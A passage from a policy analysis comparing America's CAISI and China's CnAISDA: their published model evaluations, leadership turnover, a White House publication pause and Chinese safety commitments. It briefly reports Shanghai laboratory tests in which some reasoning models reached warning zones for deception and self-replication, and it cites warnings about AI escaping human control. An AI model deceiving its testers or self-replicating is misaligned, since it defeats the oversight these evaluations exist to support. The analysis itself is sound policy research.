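| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Ability, hijacking, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with Britain) | China | Hacking |

That makes two evaluations of American models and five of Chinese ones, or six if the item on GLM-5.3 is a full evaluation.

The published reports are a small and unrepresentative part of the center's work. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only five of these reports had come out. Even if the DeepSeek report counts as three evaluations, more than 30 remained unpublished. Many of those were probably of American models, since the center's testing agreements are with American companies. NIST's slides describe cyber, chemical and biological tests for national security, whose results stay confidential.

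Confidentiality could explain the imbalance without any political motive. The center can download a Chinese model with public weights and publish what it finds, while an American company that hands over an unreleased model may expect the center to keep the results private. The center also had specific instructions in the Action Plan to publish on Chinese models.

But this explanation is incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI also had voluntary agreements in 2024, and the institute still published detailed results about their models. If the center wanted to tell the public about the risks of American AI, it could at least have published an evaluation of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which it could test without anyone's permission because the weights are public. It has used gpt-oss only as a comparison for Chinese models.

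### A new name or a new purpose?

Much of the center's technical work continued after the 2025 recasting, which supports the view that it was a change of name. The center kept its agreements with developers and its taskforce. It still tests models as agents with Inspect, a set of tools from the British institute that the US AISI was already using in 2024. The research on hijacking and the partnership with Scale both began before the change of name. Lutnick's announcement told the center to find threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". Brad Carson, whom MacKenzie quoted at the time, took this as a sign that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand".

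On this view, officials protected the work by describing it in terms the new administration liked. The findings give this some support, since a center that existed only to disparage Chinese AI would not have reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American rival or that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking unusually well.

The opposing view is that the center's purpose changed. Carvao (2025), an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School lists, described a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. A month earlier, the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) had described the change more mildly, as a continued commitment to standards with the emphasis moved from safety to "secure innovation".

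The center's own priorities are the best evidence for a change in focus. NIST's March 2026 slides list five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Preventing catastrophic accidents is not among them. The center was also preparing guidelines to help developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Its GLM-5.2 assessment even includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which are useful for tracking an economic competitor but not for judging whether the model is dangerous.

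The published tests changed too. AI research was one of their main subjects in 2024, but the results for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 include no test of it and cover ordinary software engineering instead.

Lawmakers have used the published evaluations mainly in arguments about China. A June 2026 letter about the center from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, cited the evaluation of DeepSeek V4, and Khanna's letter two months later cited the one of Kimi K3. But the published reports can't settle the dispute over whether officials are protecting safety work behind a more acceptable name or have turned to competition. Officials would publish the same reports about China in either case, though in the first they would also test American models quietly.

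The unpublished work is better evidence, and it suggests that testing for hacking, biological and chemical risks has continued. The total of more than 40 evaluations is far higher than the number the US AISI is known to have done in its first year, and a government interested only in China would not need early access to American models. The case for a real change is stronger for loss of control, which is missing from the mission text and the focus areas and has not been tested for in any published evaluation since 2024.

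It may be returning in a more practical form. Since the autumn 2026 renaming, NIST has announced key practices for "incident readiness and response" during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Developers who follow them would be better prepared to stop a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

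## What does the Chinese association do, at home and abroad?

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. It presented a plan for international cooperation in Paris in February 2025, organised a safety session at a Shanghai conference that July, and hosted a closed-door workshop on testing a year later. Some of its members test Chinese models, but they do so under their own names and very probably would without the association.

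### The experts behind it

Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build CnAISDA. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying work at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Yao gives the group its scientific standing. Xi Jinping has publicly praised Yao's work, and Yao's undergraduate programme has trained the founders of some leading Chinese AI start-ups. He also helps organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have jointly warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. In July 2024 he told a large state-backed conference in Shanghai that AI was like a new species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

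Xue, a public policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired a science ministry committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Fu, the former vice foreign minister, led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019 and runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks. CnAISDA's website did not mention her in 2025, but she announced the association in Paris and in an article for a Hong Kong newspaper. In the article, she also argued that open-source models can be safer than closed ones because outsiders can find their faults. This argument also suited Chinese industry, since many of China's best models are open.

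Zeng has made some of the starkest warnings. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. MIRI, an American institute that regards superhuman AI as a deadly danger, chose its quotations to show that China would cooperate, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion. They are good evidence of Zeng's own views, though. In April 2026 he was still saying that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

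Fu and Xue called for controllable AI before any country had an AI safety institute, so they can't have been trying to win a place in a network of institutes. That makes their concern easier to believe, but it is little evidence of whether the officials who later let them found an institute shared it.

### Rival bids and the Third Plenum

The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced publicly in June 2024, seven months after the Bletchley summit. Max Tegmark, a researcher based in the US, raised it on a panel at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference, and several Chinese speakers welcomed it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

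The Communist Party set the goal of an AI safety "supervision and regulation system" that July at its Third Plenum, where party leaders made economic and social plans for the next five years. Their decision listed the goal alongside major public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity. At least one senior official, in Jiangsu province, then connected the goal to frontier models, writing in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that it called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

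As rival groups bid to become the national institute, websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AISI. CnAISDA's Chinese name has the same literal translation. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey from that autumn by the think tank IAPS, looked for existing Chinese bodies that did similar work. It found that the Beijing Academy was already closely involved in the international dialogues, while the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wanted to do more abroad but had done little.

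Both became members of CnAISDA. Zeng's own Beijing institute did not, but Zeng appears among the leaders on the association's website.

The network did not give China the supervision system that the plenum had called for. Such a system would have to choose which models to check, get access to them, judge the results and act on bad results, and CnAISDA does none of this. AI Frontiers wrote that many observers had taken the plenum's decision as a hint that China would found an institute to test frontier models, but that what appeared was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

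Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author went to the Paris summit, suggested that the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. Either possibility would explain the association's loose design. But Beijing could still build a supervision system through its regulators.

### The Paris initiative

According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the theme of the launch in Paris was progress in AI technology and its application. The document that CnAISDA shared there was more concerned with safety. Singer and colleagues reproduce its six proposals, which ask governments, institutes, companies and others to:

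1. build a global framework, centred on the United Nations but with an active role for AI safety institutes, that can curb the spread and use of dangerous models;
2. fight disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals;
3. agree on red lines, set early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and invest more in safety research;
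4. share information about safety standards, regulation and research;
5. set up international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess global risks;
6. help developing countries govern and test AI.

The early-warning thresholds are the most specific idea in the document. Such a threshold is a level of measured ability at which people agree to act before anyone gets hurt. For example, developers might agree to restrict any model that could guide a beginner through half the steps of making a pathogen. The initiative does not specify any levels, who would set them, or what would happen when a model reached one.

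The Chinese text is also slightly weaker than the English because it calls for early warnings about systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks but does not mention thresholds. Without thresholds to commit them in advance, people can decide how worried to be after a warning comes. The difference may just be loose translation, since both versions mention red lines.

### The companies' commitments

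In July 2025 CnAISDA organised a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. It was the association's first large public activity since Paris. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that it was also the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on safety. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and held its own forum at the conference, so it had reason to welcome the attention. By its count, the number of smaller forums on AI safety and governance hardly changed, rising from 15 the year before to 16.

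Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the session that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Huo Fupeng, of the National Development and Reform Commission, confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA at the same session.

The session also produced a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. The first five commitments were unchanged and cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, and openness about models.

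The sixth commitment, originally to advance research on frontier safety, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. But the new wording drops mention of AI agents and robots. It also does not define a frontier risk, so a company could meet the commitment by studying almost any new danger. The seventh commitment, the only wholly new one, is to take part in international dialogue.

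Five companies joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is a leading Chinese developer of frontier models.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek, the best-known original signatory, signed again. AI Frontiers called it "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek, on a website that CAICT and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had launched. Both accounts could be right if the earlier names stayed on the website without each company having to endorse the new text. DeepSeek's name on that list is therefore weak evidence that it accepted the revised commitments.

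Nobody can easily check whether the companies keep their commitments. The website summarises 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found these too generic to reveal what any one company does. Chinese companies have a poor record on a similar promise, the international Seoul commitments, which Zhipu AI signed in 2024 and MiniMax and 01.AI signed around the time of the Paris summit. Signatories were supposed to publish safety frameworks that set out how much risk would trigger action. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

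The industry alliance has continued this work. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed alliance-led commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which does not mention any role for CnAISDA.

### The 2026 workshop and afterwards

CnAISDA's next known event was a closed-door workshop on the evening of 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference. The Institute for AI International Governance reported that more than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies.

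The talks were more technical than the Paris initiative. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capability, and Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". In other industries, a maturity model grades how well an organisation manages something, from improvised efforts to measured and constantly improving ones. Such a model could give a developer a high grade for its safety procedures without showing whether its latest system is dangerous.

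The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role AI safety research institutions should have, which was apparently still an open question after seventeen months. The association promised to keep advancing evaluation research, but the research its speakers presented came from its member institutions.

CnAISDA left little public trace after the workshop. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter that follows the field most closely, ran issues in September and October 2026 on the regulator's warnings about loss of control, a new national safety framework, export controls and talks with Washington. The association appears in none of the headlines, though it could still have been advising officials in private.

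### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's public work on frontier risk is the most developed of any member's. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Its steps for developers are to identify risks, set thresholds, test models against them, reduce the risks found, and decide who is responsible.

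The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend the model's development or release. The lines cover seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last three relate to loss of control.

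The laboratory then tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against these lines. The technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, says that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were also in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks too.

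As with the DualChem benchmark, good answers to dangerous questions are only indirect evidence that a model would help a real attacker.

AI Frontiers saw the tests as a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to dangers such as deception. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. But the 18 models are now old. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring of frontier models, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

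The laboratory's framework sets lines where the Paris initiative only calls vaguely for thresholds. The laboratory's ideas probably influenced the initiative, since Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in 2024, before CnAISDA existed.

### CAICT and the Beijing institute

CAICT tests more regularly than the Shanghai laboratory, though for a narrower set of risks. It launched a safety benchmark in 2024 and invites companies to enter their models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes a July 2025 safety test of 15 code-writing models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT, which is under a Chinese ministry, rated 11 of the 15 at least a medium risk and published the result. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three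 low and one "controllable".

Ding found that CAICT's reports left most results anonymous. One report described an unnamed "domestic reasoning large model" whose rate of harmful answers rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. Leaving out the name let the report disclose the problem without embarrassing the company responsible.

In November 2025, CAICT issued a report on AI safety that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Less than three months later, CAICT released a second version of its benchmark with a new frontier safety category, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

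This widened the scope, at least on paper. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and the first results were about AI agents on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would publish results for the full range of frontier risks.

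Zeng's Beijing institute has concentrated on the risks that CAICT ranked lower. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an analysis for the Asia Society by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), mentions the institute's ForesightSafety Bench, which covers robots, the autonomy of AI agents, the use of AI in science, and catastrophic and even existential risks. The institute also helps run a safety programme for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. In March 2026, more than 50 experts discussed the programme's planned report on frontier risk, due at the conference's annual summit in Wuzhen. People from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax took part, so Zeng can reach industry without CnAISDA.

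| Work | Date | Who did it | CnAISDA's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point initiative | February 2025 | CnAISDA | Presented it |
| Safety session at the World AI Conference | July 2025 | CnAISDA | Organised it |
| Revised company commitments | July 2025 | CAICT and the industry alliance | Gave them a stage |
| Risk framework and tests of 18 models | July 2025 | Shanghai laboratory, with Concordia AI | None |
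| Risk ratings of 15 models | July 2025 | CAICT | None |
| Benchmark with a frontier category | February 2026 | CAICT | None |
| ForesightSafety Bench | By July 2026 | Zeng's Beijing institute, not a member | None |
| Workshop on evaluation and standards | July 2026 | CnAISDA and four co-hosts | Organised it |

Paul Triolo, who co-wrote the Asia Society analysis, thinks that looking for a single Chinese institute may have been a mistake. In his view, China has a network of specialists in which Shanghai builds the tools to test models and Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. He finds the same pattern in Chinese policy on semiconductors and quantum technology. If he is right, anyone who looked only at CnAISDA would badly underestimate Chinese work on safety.

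Chinese AI safety research has grown from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a Concordia AI database cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. But these papers reflect what researchers care about, and many researchers would have chosen the subject whatever the government thought.

### Has WAICO replaced it?

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. That September, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the proposed organisation would soon replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

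Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them. No major Western democracy joined. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, the UN secretary-general attended, and Xi praised the organisation in a speech the next day.

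CnAISDA has never had that kind of attention from China's leaders. WAICO is the body Beijing now puts forward when it talks to the world about AI.

Its job is different, though. The conference's official statement, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), says WAICO aims to bridge "the AI divide" by helping developing countries build and govern AI. It also calls on leading developers to put guardrails on their models and says AI must stay under human control, but it does not assign either task to WAICO. Alvin Graylin, another of the Asia Society writers, describes the organisation as an infrastructure and training initiative for the developing world.

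WAICO also differs in its members, which are governments. None of the founders named in these accounts belonged to the original international network of AI safety institutes, so a Chinese scientist who wanted to compare test methods with British or Singaporean counterparts would find few of them in WAICO. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA held its workshop for that kind of audience, and the organisers still described CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with AI safety research institutions.

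So the prediction has come true for Chinese AI diplomacy in general but not for talks among safety specialists. That could change, because WAICO is open to all countries and had not published a substantive work programme as of July. If WAICO set up its own panel on frontier safety, there would be little that only CnAISDA could do.

### A ticket abroad or a foothold at home

One reading is that Beijing created CnAISDA to gain entry to international talks. It launched the association, with an English-only website, at a foreign summit, and the only wholly new promise in the revised commitments was to join global discussions. Even the July 2026 workshop drew many foreign delegates and embassy staff.

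The other reading is that worried experts used the opportunity to gain some initial influence over Chinese policy. They included catastrophic and existential risks in a document that an officially backed Chinese body presented to the world, and they got a planning official to publicly endorse their association.

Some of them have since gained more direct influence. In March 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up an AI safety working group. Zhou Bowen chairs the group and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair; CnAISDA lists both among its leaders. At the group's first meeting, Zhou urged it to anticipate frontier risks. Its priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents and assessments of companies' safety maturity. A researcher from Zhou's laboratory gave a presentation on such assessments at CnAISDA's workshop that summer.

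This is the best evidence for the foothold, but it doesn't show that Zhou and Wei were chosen because of the association. Both were obvious choices anyway, since Zhou runs the country's most capable public testing laboratory and Wei works for a think tank that has helped write AI standards for years. The party's leadership also doesn't depend on CnAISDA for warnings. When the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI in April 2025, the expert who briefed it was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association. Three months later, Zheng warned publicly that AI able to train itself could escape human control.

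Both readings can be true because the government and the experts wanted different things from the same arrangement. Beijing needed people whom foreign scientists would take seriously, and the best candidates had spent years warning about catastrophe. These experts needed official standing, which Beijing could grant without spending money or restricting any company.

This kind of arrangement can gradually affect policy at home. Chinese experts at international meetings learn what foreign testers measure, and their institutions adopt some of the methods. A standards body may then write the methods into guidance, and a regulator may eventually require them. The company commitments followed part of this path. Developers made commitments in Seoul, China's industry alliance wrote a domestic version, and CnAISDA publicized the revised text nationally. The process then stalled because nobody published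 enough to show whether the companies had kept their promises.

Developers still seem largely unconvinced. After attending a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin reported that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo, who was at the same conference, thought official and expert thinking had changed a great deal in a year. The two accounts are compatible because the experts who go to safety workshops do not decide when a company releases a model.

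A role in those decisions would be much stronger evidence that Beijing takes frontier risk seriously. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory suspected that a new DeepSeek model was close to a red line for biological weapons. As Graylin and colleagues point out, there is little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand to see the model before release, or that its findings would automatically affect a regulator's approval. The laboratory also builds competing models, so DeepSeek might reasonably object to being judged by it.

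Beijing would go further than Washington has with its own center if it gave CnAISDA or one of its members the right to test such models first and told regulators to act on the results. CAICT could take a smaller step by publishing its loss-of-control results with the companies' names attached. It already has the benchmark and would need no new law.

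## How independent are the institutes of the governments they serve?

Neither institute has much protection from its government. In 2026, Trump administration officials replaced the US center's new director within days, told the center to pause its public reports on AI models, and drew its senior staff closer to the White House. CnAISDA's members are universities and research bodies under the influence of the Communist Party or Chinese ministries, but several of their experts have published stark warnings about AI.

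### Why independence bears on commitment

A government that worries about a danger wants its testers to report it, even when the news embarrasses a leading company or a minister. Testers who fear for their jobs may soften a bad result, or avoid running tests that could produce one. An unconcerned government would rather not risk the embarrassment, so letting testers report freely is a sign that a government takes the danger seriously.

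Testers may be free to report their findings to officials but not to the public. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an institute tests 100 models and finds 20 dangerous. If officials withhold 15 of the warnings and publish everything else, the public sees 85 reports, of which 5 (about 6%) are warnings, but officials still know the true figure is 20%. If testers instead report 15 of the dangerous models as safe to please their superiors, officials also see only 5 warnings in 100 reports and misjudge the danger about as badly as the public does.

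A government can keep an institute's results secret and still be serious about the risk. Pressuring the institute to reach particular results is much harder to reconcile with concern about the risk, and much harder for outsiders to see. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as who runs the institute, who can dismiss that person, and which findings it publishes.

### The center's directors

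Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the US AISI, resigned shortly after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Singer and colleagues cite her resignation as one reason the institute's future looked unclear. The resignation is weak evidence of political pressure, because people who build an office for one president often leave under the next.

A leadership change in April 2026 is more telling. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An unnamed department official thanked Burns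 and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman's statement praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and did not mention Burns.

Press reports went further than the department did. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July, also reports that the White House removed Burns after four days. At the time, the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

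Burns would have had to judge the models of a company he had just left, which was a reasonable argument against him, but the department knew where he had worked when it chose him and did not give that reason. The center also employs Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, so the administration had no general objection to people from the leading laboratories. If the reports about Anthropic are right, the administration based its decision about who would run the center's tests on a quarrel with one of the companies being tested.

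Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his selection. The department confirmed his resignation but gave no reason. The Hill reported that his position had always been temporary, although the department had introduced him in April as "the next Director" and had not mentioned a time limit.

Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting head of the center. He still held both jobs in November. Someone running a whole agency has little time, and perhaps little desire, to defend a small office in arguments with the White House.

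### What the publication halt covered

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report and named one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. The center's staff would keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

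The order of 2 June may explain the pause. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, explained that the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Officials may well have wanted to settle who could release what before the center published anything more. But the Journal's sources also described a turf dispute, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

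The White House did not publicly confirm or explain the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions, according to the story on ABC News.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The center publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
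| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Journal reports the pause |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | Budd asks the White House to let the center publish |
| 8 July | The center completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | The center publishes the assessment |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research |

The pause, as Gizmodo described it, had no exception for Chinese models. Yet the center assessed a Chinese model that came out a week after the Journal's report, and published the result in July. It is unclear from the document whether officials had only American models in mind, soon relaxed the pause for Chinese ones, or cleared this assessment as a special case. CAISI dated the cover 8 July but included Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, the day of release, so staff were still editing that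 day. The White House could have reviewed the text in those nine days, but that is also an ordinary time for a government office to prepare a report.

The center's earlier output makes the effect of the pause even harder to see. Its last published evaluation of an American model was from December 2024, eighteen months before the order to stop, so the order did not interrupt a regular series of such reports in June. Its reports on Chinese models show no obvious gap either. It published the GLM-5.2 assessment 77 days after the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come more than four months after the report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Without the Journal's sources, someone following the center's website would probably not have noticed a pause.

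The center released results on at least two Chinese models in July and was still publishing draft guidance in the autumn, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. The statement may have been accurate for model evaluations by November. The pattern of releases suggests that the lasting restriction applied to results on American models, and that Chinese models were exempt for at least part of the summer, but no official has published the terms.

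Security concerns could justify some of this. According to the Journal, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed account of what such a model can attack might help an attacker. But the GLM-5.2 assessment included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, so whoever approved it did not consider them secret. Officials could have removed dangerous details from each report and let the center publish the rest. A short pause to write rules for doing so would be easy to defend, but the Associated Press found the center silent five months later.

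The administration has also withheld information that would be of little use to an attacker. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connected the removal to a fight inside the administration over who should oversee AI. In September, the national cyber director's office reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office then declined, in the autumn, to produce key documents on the voluntary testing framework.

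Budd's request was mild. He asked officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible", and he stressed its work on the security flaws of Chinese models. Four days later, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the request more firmly, as a call to resume publishing. If the White House had published only the results on Chinese models, it would have met much of his argument about competition, though he also wrote that open findings help the whole research field.

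### The White House reporting line

Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the center. This suggests he knew that Cairncross and Kratsios were in charge. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information in which a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited the two men to co-manage the center. That would be around April, the month Burns lost the job. If the account is right, Cairncross was already one of the center's managers when he helped order the pause.

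The same report described a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. Neither the White House nor the department could immediately be reached for comment.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story does not name the office. Their account agrees with The Information's on the main point, and the two accounts appear to come from different people, so the arrangement is probably real. It is less certain that the three officials have moved.

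An informal line of command makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Officially, Raman runs the center and answers to Lutnick. If the center never publishes a report on an American model, Congress cannot easily find out whether Raman, Lutnick or someone in the White House made that decision.

One of the two White House managers has since changed. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the cyber director's office until the Senate confirmed a permanent head. He was already in charge of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, as *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported in October.

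If the reporting line belongs to the office and not to Cairncross personally, some of the center's senior people now answer to the head of American intelligence. Officials fought over a very similar arrangement in the spring. The national cyber director had proposed a center for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* described an administration sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role. Clayton's appointments may have given the agencies part of that role anyway. Intelligence agencies rarely publish their findings, but they have long experience giving leaders bad news in private.

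### Political control or more influence?

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that politics would shape decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge. Others said that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

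The hopeful view has some support, because the center had little influence where it was, and staff who work for the president's advisers might at least be included in the next decision. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and the center seems to have tested it just days before it went offline, but a struggle among advisers close to the president decided the outcome. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved.

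Britain's institute shows that testers can be close to power and still speak in public. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Like the US center, it cannot regulate anyone, but Transformer judged that it had more influence across its government. Its findings also reach the public through the companies. OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the US center. (The companies choose what goes into these documents, so the US center may have found problems that they left out.)

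In Washington, though, the center published fewer findings and had no permanent director as it moved closer to the White House. None of the reports alleges that an official changed a test result, and two sources told Transformer in July that the center's testing and research were continuing as before. There is therefore strong evidence of political control over who leads the center and what the public learns, but little evidence about whether accurate findings reach decision-makers, which matters more for judging how seriously the government takes the risk.

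The record so far fits better with a White House that wanted to control the message than with one that brought the center closer to use its expertise, though the arrangement is only weeks old. If it wanted the expertise, it would probably soon appoint a respected director, find more money for the center, and change some decisions after a worrying test. None of this had visibly happened by the end of November.

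Transformer argued that a founding law would help insulate the center from politics. Such a law would make the center harder to abolish, but it might do less to protect the center's freedom to speak. Jay Obernolte's bill would allow the director to publish evaluations without requiring it, and a director whom the White House can remove after four days would probably not publish evaluations it would dislike.

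### What CnAISDA's members can say

The Chinese government has less need to control CnAISDA directly, because the association has no known staff or budget of its own and its members already answer to the party or the state. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues write that research priorities therefore stay in line with national objectives. Presidents also influence appointments, funding and the fate of research centres, so a professor at Tsinghua has good reason to avoid embarrassing the leadership.

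The industry ministry that houses CAICT and CCID helps shape China's AI rules and also wants Chinese industry to grow. If CAICT found that a leading Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, the ministry would want to know but might not want foreign customers to find out. The US center has a milder version of the same problem. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department because the department's main mission is economic growth.

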